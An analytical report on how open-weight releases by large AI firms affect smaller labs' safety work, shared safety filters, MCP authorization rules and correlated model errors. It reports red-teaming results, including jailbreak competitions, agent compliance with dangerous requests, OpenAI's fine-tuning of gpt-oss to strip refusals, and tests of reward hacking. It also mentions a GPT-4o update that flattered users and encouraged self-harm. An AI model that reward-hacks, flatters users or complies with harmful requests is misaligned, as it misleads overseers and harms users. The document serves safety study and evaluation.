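If a free model only gives firms an alternative they could threaten to use, it lowers the provider's fees but not its safety investment, as long as the provider still makes a profit. Lower income therefore doesn't automatically mean less safety. The provider in Tsoy's model invests whenever extra safety brings in more than it costs, and it never runs short of cash, unlike a struggling lab or a small airline.

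If firms switch to the free model, each has to do its own safety training. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety. If its previous provider supplied 60, the firm only had to add 40, but with a free model that has no safety training, it must add all 100. Safety is unchanged, though the firms repeat one another's work. If the previous provider supplied 150 units, however, safety drops to 100 after the switch. The loss would be smaller with a free model that already had some safety training, such as Muse Spark Open.

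Tsoy's theory covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, and he explicitly leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency has a commercial reason to stop its chatbot from giving bad legal advice, because its customers will complain, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mainly harm other people. The theory also assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful, so a firm doesn't have to choose between safety and speed.

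## What do smaller labs do about safety after a large open release?

Smaller labs that publish their weights have shown little evidence of safety work, whether or not a strong free model had just appeared. A few have become more careful in 2026. No published study isolates the effect of a rival's open release on a lab's safety effort, so it is unclear why those few changed.

### Signs of safety effort

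Labs rarely publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders rely on indirect signs such as safety frameworks, documents in which developers explain how they will look for serious risks and respond to them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A developer with a high grade has promised the right things but may not keep those promises.

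Pre-release tests are closer to actual safety work. Developers often describe them in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. But a lab can test thoroughly and publish nothing, or write a long card about easy tests. Safety staff are also hard to count, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may not have "safety" in their job title.

Independent tests of a finished model don't depend on what the lab discloses, but they measure how the model behaves rather than how much work the lab put into safety. A lab that builds on someone else's well-behaved model can score well without having paid for the safety training.

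### The AI Safety Index

The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

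| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | F | C− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

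The three leaders, which keep their best models closed, have an average score of 2.32, compared with 0.56 for the three smaller open-weight labs, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Mistral. Neither size nor openness alone explains the gap. Alibaba has far more money than Zhipu but scored almost the same, and xAI keeps its leading models closed but scored below both.

The index includes no small closed lab. xAI is closed but belongs to SpaceX, so it has plenty of money. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, published a safety framework in 2025, which suggests that a small lab has the resources to write one.

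Part of the gap in scores comes from differences in disclosure. Zhipu was the only one of the five lowest-scoring companies to answer the institute's survey, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. One indicator also measures whether a company prevents people from removing its safeguards by fine-tuning. Companies can control fine-tuning when they sell access to a model, but mostly can't once they publish its weights.

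Zhipu did much worse than Meta on risk assessment but better on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and real incidents. The better score on current harms doesn't necessarily mean Zhipu's models are safer, because reviewers marked Meta down partly for harm to children, and a company with billions of users is more likely to have such incidents.

### How the models behave in tests

Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested how often 15 open-weight models carry out dangerous requests when they work as agents. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes the results, which Arena published on 3 December. Arena took 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Each model attempted each request five times on a computer without internet access, and other AI models judged whether it had helped.

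On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The best and worst results both came from smaller labs. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% of runs, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate, at 8.4%. These labs all compete with many of the same free models, but this competition has not pushed them to a common level of safety. Arena has not yet tested closed models in the same way.

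In one test, Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, compared open and closed models on reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, for example by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models cheated even more: SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

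A large budget doesn't guarantee safeguards that withstand attack. In a November competition described in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, people tried to make 24 models misbehave. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia, one of the world's richest companies, was the easiest to break. Attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

Some comparisons also measure different things for open and closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines how often models refuse harmful requests with how often they answer harmless ones. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters, but runs open models on its own machines without filters. This gives a realistic picture of what a malicious user could do with each model, but it is a poor measure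 of a lab's safety effort because it leaves out any filters that an open-weight lab built for its own service.

### Zhipu, Moonshot and Mistral

In May 2024, Zhipu signed an international pledge in Seoul to publish a safety framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their commitments, and Zhipu still had not published a framework in July 2026. By then, a Chinese state-affiliated institute had tested 15 open coding models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, most of which lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

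Zhipu was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it launched on 14 August 2026, about a month after Moonshot's Kimi K3. It delayed publishing the weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab delaying weights for that reason, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, but only the refusal training stays with the model when someone downloads it.

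The model's new abilities are a more likely reason for the delay than competition from K3, because a lab that has just lost its lead among open models would normally want to publish quickly. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor. A delay also had a commercial advantage, since Zhipu could be the only seller of its new model for a while.

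Zhipu also worked with more than ten security teams to search 269 software projects and found 2,436 vulnerabilities, which it has been reporting to China's national databases. This work makes other people's software safer and advertises Zhipu's skill in cybersecurity, but it doesn't test whether GLM-5.3 would help an attacker.

**Moonshot** had not published a large model's weights before DeepSeek released R1, so there is no earlier baseline for comparison. Its July 2025 technical report on K2 compared how K2 and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba responded to harmful requests and to common tricks for getting around refusals. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* listed "Kimi curbs cyber offense" among the month's developments. Kimi K3.1 Pro's good result in Arena's test fits with this, but Arena published no comparable result for an older Kimi, so it is unclear how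 much Moonshot has improved. The Future of Life Institute did not rate the company.

**Mistral** has faced a strong free rival throughout its history. It published its first model in September 2023, two months after Meta's Llama 2, and stated in the documentation that the model had no moderation mechanisms. Three years later, it let outsiders test Large 4 before release, which was clearly more cautious. But Mistral announced that plan before Meta published Muse Spark Open, so Meta's release did not prompt it.

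Mistral may also do more on safety than its last place in the index suggests. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. Developers don't always have to publish the framework in full, so an outside reviewer could miss work that the AI Office has seen.

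All three labs took more visible precautions as free competing models improved. But their own models also became more dangerous, new laws took effect, and investors gave the labs more money. Any of these could have produced the same change. A rival's release might even have led the labs to do less on safety than they otherwise would have.

The index's grades over time don't settle the question either. Between the winter 2025 edition and July 2026, Zhipu fell from D to D− and DeepSeek from D to F. Meta had stopped publishing its best model's weights in April, so the declines don't coincide with a surge of Meta releases. The institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer, which could have changed the grades on their own. The evidence behind the grades predates the releases of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open.

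### OpenAI's misuse tests for gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields.

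The biology training used tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model search the web. The cybersecurity training involved breaking into test systems to find a hidden piece of text. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

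Users of open weights can remove a model's refusals, so OpenAI's approach suits these models much better than an ordinary refusal test, which measures only the model as published. The approach still depends on OpenAI's guess about what an attacker could do, and attackers may later find better training methods.

No smaller lab appears to have published a comparable test of a model deliberately trained for misuse. Ten months after gpt-oss was released, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Zhipu, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. The safeguards Zhipu described for GLM-5.3 two months later did not include such a test either.

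Lack of technical skill is probably not the main obstacle to misuse testing. 吕 reports that Zhipu kept the same base model for GLM-5.3 and got all of its improvement from further training, much of it reinforcement learning. A lab that can do this could also train a copy of its model for misuse as a test. But the test would use computing power that the lab could use to build a better model, and a bad result might force it to cancel the release.

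OpenAI's comparison with other open models also creates a problem as those models improve. Suppose a lab's model scores 50 on a test of dangerous skills. If the best open model scores 40, publishing the lab's model gives attackers something new. Once a large firm publishes a model that scores 60, the lab can argue that its own model adds no danger, and do less to make it safe. The argument is reasonable for one release, but it lets one careless publisher lower the standard for everyone else. The same comparison gives a lab with an unusually capable model more reason for caution, which may be part of why Zhipu was cautious with GLM-5.3.

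### Legal duties and exemptions

Law may influence smaller Chinese labs' safety work more than rivals' releases do. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as regulatory compliance, not as a research priority of their own. If so, a rival's open release would have little effect on their safety spending as long as the rules stayed the same.

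The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It exempts models with an open-source licence and public weights from this requirement, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that developers charge for or models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

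Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took about half as much computing as the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Mistral's main run for Large 4 was probably closer to the threshold. If each of the 4,000 chips performed 500 trillion useful operations a second for two months, the total would be about 10²⁵. Small differences in efficiency could therefore decide whether a lab of Mistral's size must run safety tests by law.

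California and New York set much higher thresholds. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires a published safety framework only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the same revenue threshold for frameworks. Meta and Amazon are far above that threshold, while Zhipu, with revenue of about $27 million in the first half of 2025, was far below it.

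These thresholds spare small labs a cost that their largest competitors must pay. They also remove a legal minimum for safety spending at the labs most likely to cut it when a free model reduces their income.

A free release can also change a lab's legal duties. A lab that trains its own large base model may be responsible for it under the EU's rules. If the lab fine-tunes a free one instead, the European Commission's guidelines generally treat it as the developer of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so a lab that stops training base models usually no longer has a duty to test them and relies on whatever testing the original publisher did.

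### How the definition of open source affects releases

An exemption for open models gives developers a reason to meet the legal definition of "open". *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how that definition changes what developers release. Definitions vary widely. Singapore's proposed framework expects an open-source developer to provide everything needed to retrain the model, including the data, while many companies call a model open source after publishing only its weights.

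In the theory, a developer chooses how open to make its model, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). A regulator sets a threshold, and a developer below it pays a penalty, which represents the cost of duties that open models are exempt from. Another company then adapts the model and shares its revenue with the developer. More openness makes adaptation cheaper, but it reduces the developer's revenue and raises the cost of release, which includes managing the safety risks of an open model.

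Suppose the model's quality is 1 and adaptation doesn't improve it. The developer keeps half of the revenue if the model is closed, gains 0.15 in reputation if it is fully open, and pays 0.01 to run a closed model. Its payoff is then

0.49 − 1.34 × openness − penalty,

where the penalty applies only if openness is below the threshold. The developer does best either by staying closed or by being just open enough to meet the threshold.

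| Threshold | Penalty | Payoff if closed | Payoff if just open enough | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.09 | Opens the model |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.04 | −0.31 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.11 | −0.31 | Releases nothing |

A stricter definition can therefore make models less open. It can also leave the developer paying a penalty without helping anyone who wants to adapt the model. Qiu and colleagues find that better models need a larger penalty, because their developers lose more by opening them. In the example, a model of quality 5 would need a penalty five times as large.

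A well-chosen threshold and penalty can leave both the developer and the company adapting its model better off when the model is weak, because cheaper adaptation creates enough extra revenue to share. When the model is strong, openness mostly moves money from the developer to the adapting company.

This theory includes no competing developer, so it can't predict how a smaller lab would respond when a dominant firm opens its model. It also leaves out safety risks to the public. The European exemption has a related problem, because it rewards a small lab for publishing its model but not for making it safe. A lab below the computing threshold can qualify by using the right licence, publishing the weights and providing some basic information about the model, without testing whether the model is dangerous.

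## Do shared models, tools and protocols make safety methods more alike?

A lab that builds on another firm's model, safety filter or protocol adopts some of that firm's safety decisions. When many labs build on the same release, their products become more alike, though less than their common origin suggests. Fine-tuning often weakens the original model's safety training. Developers have copied the design of Meta's safety filter but not its exact list of harms, and MCP's rules cover permissions, not what a model should refuse. Models from unrelated companies also make many of the same mistakes, so choosing a different base model gives a lab less independence than it might expect.

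### Ten products and one test

Suppose ten companies sell products that use language models, and each product has a 10% chance of failing a certain safety test. On average, one product fails whether or not they share a base model, but sharing one makes them more likely to fail together. The table shows what happens if products on the same base model always pass or fail together.

| | Average failures | Chance that all ten fail | Chance that at least one fails |
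|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent products | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| Two independent bases, five products on each | 1 | 1 in 100 | 19% |
| One shared base | 1 | 1 in 10 | 10% |

A shared base makes it far more likely that all the products fail together, but also more likely that none fails. A hospital that switches to a second product when the first one fails needs at least one that works, so it is better off with independent products. Someone looking for dangerous instructions needs only one product to provide them, so independent products are riskier if that person tries the same request on all ten, with a 65% chance that at least one complies. However, an attacker who keeps searching benefits from a shared base, because a method that works on one product then works on all of them.

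### What a product inherits from its base model

A company that adapts an open model inherits the publisher's safety training, including any gaps. This could affect a very large number of products. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that public sites host millions of models, many descended from a fairly small number of base releases. Flaws may also spread without anyone copying the weights. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that a large model's weaknesses can pass unnoticed to smaller models that developers train on its outputs.

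But products don't reliably inherit a base model's safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that fine-tuning can remove this training even when the new examples are harmless, and that most well-meaning developers probably don't know this. In the paper's own experiments, trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety results. Ten products built on one base model may therefore fail on different requests, mainly because each has lost a different part of the same protection rather than because their developers tried ten methods.

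*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that small models can differ in which jailbreaks work on them even when they share all their training. In the main comparison, changing the safety data cut the models' average vulnerability from 0.49 to 0.25. This suggests that a lab can still make a real difference to safety by doing its own safety training on a shared base.

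Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, so the publisher's tests provide little information about the products that others build from it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* adds that nobody is required to test those products before people use them, so any testing is left to the company that did the fine-tuning.

### Filters built on competitors' models

A safety filter is a separate model that reads a user's request, and often the main model's answer, and judges whether they are harmful. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard with establishing the usual design, in which a language model reads a list of harm categories along with the text, then reports whether the text is safe and, if not, which categories it violates. The paper also used Llama Guard 3 as the teacher for much smaller filters that can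 run on ordinary processors. When Llama Guard 3 misjudges a request, many of these smaller filters will probably misjudge it too.

Several large firms have adopted the same general approach. The table uses descriptions from *TRACE* (2026), *Opir* (2026) and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which all compare filters.

| Filter | Developer | What the developer started from |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama |
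| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | Qwen3 |
| Aegis | Nvidia | Llama Guard |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard | Nvidia | Llama 3.1 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | Nvidia | Gemma 3, trained on reasoning written by Qwen3 |

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba each built filters on their own models, so several separate versions of the same method exist. Nvidia relied much more on other firms' releases, although it could easily have afforded to start from scratch. Its newest filter in the table could have inherited mistakes from both Google and Alibaba.

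The filters' harm categories vary more than their design. The first Llama Guard had six categories, according to *Opir*, and Aegis, which Nvidia made by fine-tuning Llama Guard, had 13. Nvidia later changed its list to 12 main categories and nine finer ones. The study that trained small filters on Llama Guard's judgments could not directly compare those filters with several others because the categories differed too much.

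Where the lists do converge, both Meta and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, have contributed. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Meta aligned Llama Guard 2's categories with MLCommons guidelines, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* gives the same origin for the categories in Llama Guard 4. Meta's filters have therefore helped to spread MLCommons' list, which other developers could have adopted without Meta.

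Some newer filters let each developer decide what counts as harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a filter that applies a policy written by the developer who deploys it. A game company and a school could use the same weights, with the company allowing violent stories and the school blocking them. Both would still be exposed to the same errors in how the filter interprets a policy.

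Published adoption figures are sparse, and they don't show that large firms' filters have replaced smaller labs' own. The clearest success is a filter for sexual images from FalconsAI, which is not one of the large AI firms. It has 90.5 million downloads a month, the second most of any model on Hugging Face, according to *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* by ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools. PromptLayer's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists only 31,000 downloads for the larger version of OpenAI's filter. PromptLayer, which sells software for managing prompts, copied that figure from Hugging Face, so it may be out of date. The two numbers are also hard to compare, because a small image filter is much easier to run than a language model with 120 billion parameters, and automated systems may download the image filter many times.

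### MCP's permission rules

A common protocol can apply the same security rule to thousands of unrelated products. MCP, for example, has rules for AI applications that use restricted tools on someone's behalf, such as a travel assistant that needs to read a user's calendar. An authorization server, often run by the calendar company, asks the user for approval and then issues the assistant a token, a digital pass for certain actions. The assistant sends the token to the MCP server that provides the calendar.

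The MCP version published on 28 July 2026 tightened several of these steps. The table combines rules from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and the project's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026).

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Use MCP's authorization system at all | Optional |
| An MCP server accepts only tokens issued for it | Required |
| An application asks only for the permissions it needs | Recommended |
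| An authorization server identifies itself in its response | Recommended |
| An application checks that identity when the response includes it | Required |
| An MCP server questions the user only while handling a request | Required |

The identity check is meant to stop an application connected to several authorization servers from mistaking one server's response for another's. Lauber (2026) proposed the check in March, and four months later it became mandatory for every application that follows the new version. The protection is incomplete because authorization servers don't yet have to identify themselves. If a server hasn't announced that it will do so and its response gives no identity, the application proceeds anyway. The project expects to require identification in a later version.

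These rules make products more alike, but many companies already followed similar ones. MCP builds on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow one app to use your account with another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes six changes to authorization in the new version and finds that none introduces a fundamentally new idea. Without MCP, companies might have connected agents to tools in many different ways, but many would probably still have used OAuth.

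Shared code makes implementations more alike than the written rules do. Most developers will probably use one of the popular official software kits for MCP rather than write their own implementation. The MCP project runs a common test of whether kits follow the specification, and its blog (2026) reports that the Ruby kit passed every part. An error in one of these kits, or a correction to it, could reach a very large number of products, though corrections may take time. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists an older way of registering applications that the project now discourages but still allows, and the project's policy gives developers at least twelve months before such a feature is removed.

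MCP's rules don't cover how a lab trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, what it removes from the training data or how it studies the model's internals, so a lab can adopt MCP and keep its own methods for all three. MCP makes one layer of safety more uniform, but because authorization is optional, not every product has that layer.

### How often models make the same mistakes

If models from different companies failed independently, a lab could reduce the risk of shared failure by choosing another base model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors are independent in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

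| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM, a Stanford benchmark | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

A common origin explained some of the agreement. Two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models with the same network architecture agreed 7.6 percentage points more than others, and models from the same company agreed 6.6 points more. These effects are much smaller than the 29-point gap between the average pair's agreement and chance. Models can share an architecture without sharing weights, so the 7.6-point figure probably understates the effect of building on the same weights.

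More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. If it continues, the field could lose variety as models improve, whether or not dominant firms release their weights.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller test of trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that a gap between price and true value could explain. The remaining behaviour was more similar among more capable models, while having the same provider made no clear difference. This is weaker evidence than the leaderboard results because seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them.

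Similar mistakes limit what anyone gains by adding more models. If N forecasters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents that used the same model. Ten such agents are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. In the experiment, a market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone, at 70.2%.

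*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher error correlations (0.74 to 0.82) between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But these numbers exaggerate how alike the models are. The study defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives every sensible forecaster a large error in the same direction. For example, two people who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

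Differences in question difficulty cause a related problem in the multiple-choice results. If half the questions were easy and half were hard, and two unrelated models each got 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, they would both be wrong on the same question 41% of the time. An analyst who knew only that each model was right half the time would expect 25%, and might attribute the difference to shared training.

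Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two sets of answers, adjusting for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative. They also showed that this adjustment can hide real similarity. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models looked unrelated, because any question that all of them failed counted as hard. When they added more varied models, the similarity reappeared. They concluded that they could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

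The remedy for shared failures depends on their cause. If models fail together because they share a base, labs can fix the problem by using several bases, but if some requests are hard for every current model, labs need better methods. The cause makes no difference to someone who uses one product as a backup for another, since both fail on the same questions either way. These measurements all concern exams, forecasts or trades, so they are only indirect evidence about whether safety training fails on the same requests.

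### Models as safety judges

Shared mistakes can also weaken safety testing. Open auditing tools such as Anthropic's Petri use one model to question another and a third to grade the conversation. A smaller lab that adopts such a tool gets a much more thorough test than it might have built itself. But if many labs use the same scenarios and grader, they may all miss the same problem.

Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models to grade exam answers. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct. Each grader therefore overestimated the accuracy of models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Grading safety tests may work differently, but the result is a good reason for a lab to use a grader from another model family and have people check a sample of its grades.

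### Why firms might choose a shared tool that leaves them worse off

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The familiar worry is that one unexpected problem could cause them all to fail. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can also do harm in normal conditions, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own method.

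In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking that is the same for every buyer. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Say three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and $0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. The table shows a firm's average gain in thousands of dollars. It uses one of the paper's ranking models, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order.

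| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 63.8 | 61.8 |

The shared ranking is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gains 61.8, compared with 62.1 if both had kept their own rankings. Under the shared ranking, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on a list that may already have been wrong, whereas its own ranking would give it a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

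The loss in this example is small and occurs only when the shared ranking puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing. The theorem shows that some harmful level of accuracy exists under fairly general conditions, but it doesn't establish how wide the harmful range is.

Safety filters also differ from hiring because two labs can block the same dangerous request, but two firms can't hire the same person. However, when a company checks each request with two filters, the second is more useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, just like a second opinion on a job applicant.

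### The case for a common tool

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than many scholars think. Critics often object that if every employer uses the same algorithm, they will all reject the same person. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs stays the same, so the same number of people end up without one. An employer that ranks someone second may hire that person once the top candidate has taken another job. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds a limit to how much monoculture can reduce total welfare in one model of hiring.

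This answer doesn't work for safety filters. Employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, but a filter can block any number of requests. It checks each request separately, so a request that gets past a shared filter will get through wherever that filter is used.

Two of Hedden and Raghavan's other arguments apply much better. The first is that a fault such as bias is easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. The second accepts that several different algorithms contain more information than one of similar quality, but adds that a common tool could combine them. For example, a shared service might run three independent filters and block a request if any of them flags it. If each filter misses 10% of harmful requests, the three together would miss 0.1%. If each also wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, together they would block almost 6%. Hedden and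 Raghavan are unsure whether such combinations are practical, and overlapping mistakes would reduce the benefit.

A good shared tool can also be better than ten weak ones, even when used alone. In the ten-product example, suppose a shared filter lowers each product's chance of failure from 10% to 1%. The average number of failures falls from 1 to 0.1, but the chance that all ten fail together rises from one in ten billion to one in a hundred. The shared filter is the better choice unless ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times as much harm as ten separate ones. That is almost certainly not the case for insults or bad legal advice, but it might be for help with a large cyberattack, since defenders could be overwhelmed by simultaneous attacks that they could have handled one at a time.

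### Whether a repair reaches everyone

Whether one fix can correct a common flaw for everybody depends on how people use the shared tool. A developer that runs a filter as an online service can correct it for all users at once, but if people have downloaded the weights, each of them has to install the correction.

Many developers seem to use shared models without checking that they are safe. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public database had flagged for security problems, such as files that can run hostile code when opened. They found that public code in more than 5,000 projects still named 3,757 of these models (22%). Developers had also made 419 fine-tuned versions of flagged models and put flagged models into more than 1,200 online applications. In the recurring code patterns they identified, the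 researchers saw no sign that developers checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it.

Some of that code may be abandoned, and a reference to a model doesn't prove that anyone still runs it. These are also ordinary software vulnerabilities, not failures of safety training. But they are easier to detect than a gap in a model's refusals, and developers can often avoid them by using a safer file format. If developers ignore warnings about these problems, they will probably ignore warnings about subtler ones too.

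Flaws in inherited safety training are the hardest to repair because each company has changed the weights in its own way. A filter is easier to replace because it is separate from the main model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that developers can apply to a fine-tuned model without further training. The test models came from a pool of about 2,700 published derivatives of four small base models. If such patches work well, one research team could help thousands of products, though each developer would still have to apply the patch.

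A shared tool is therefore better when it is much more accurate than what labs would build themselves, when one failure anywhere is enough to cause the harm, and when its users install corrections. Several independent tools are better when they check or back up one another, when simultaneous failures would be especially damaging, or when nobody can correct the shared tool in time.

Shared behaviour can help or do harm, depending on the situation. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which all the AI traders in each run used the same model. When the traders had accurate information about a share's value, adding more AI traders brought the price closer to that value. When every trader read the same false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large in a market made up entirely of AI traders as in one with none. Ross and colleagues didn't mix models in these markets, so their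 results don't show how much a second model would have helped. Traders using different models might have made the same mistake after reading the same false commentary.

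## Does access to weights let outsiders develop different safety methods?

Access to weights lets outsiders do safety research they couldn't do through a paid service, but most of the methods they have produced extend what large labs were already doing. Research on safeguards that survive retraining differs more from the labs' work, because a firm that keeps its weights private has less need for such safeguards. However, the most promising of these safeguards come from groups that trained their own small models on public data, which a dominant firm's release did little to make possible.

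### What weights add to a paid service

A customer of a closed model can send it text and study its replies. A researcher who has the weights can also record the model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces as it processes a text, and alter them to see how the reply changes. The researcher can also retrain the model, for instance to test whether a safety measure still works afterward. Downloaded weights stay the same, so someone else can repeat the experiment years later.

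Developers can change closed models after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The withdrawal protected users, but it also prevented anyone outside OpenAI from repeating those tests on the same version.

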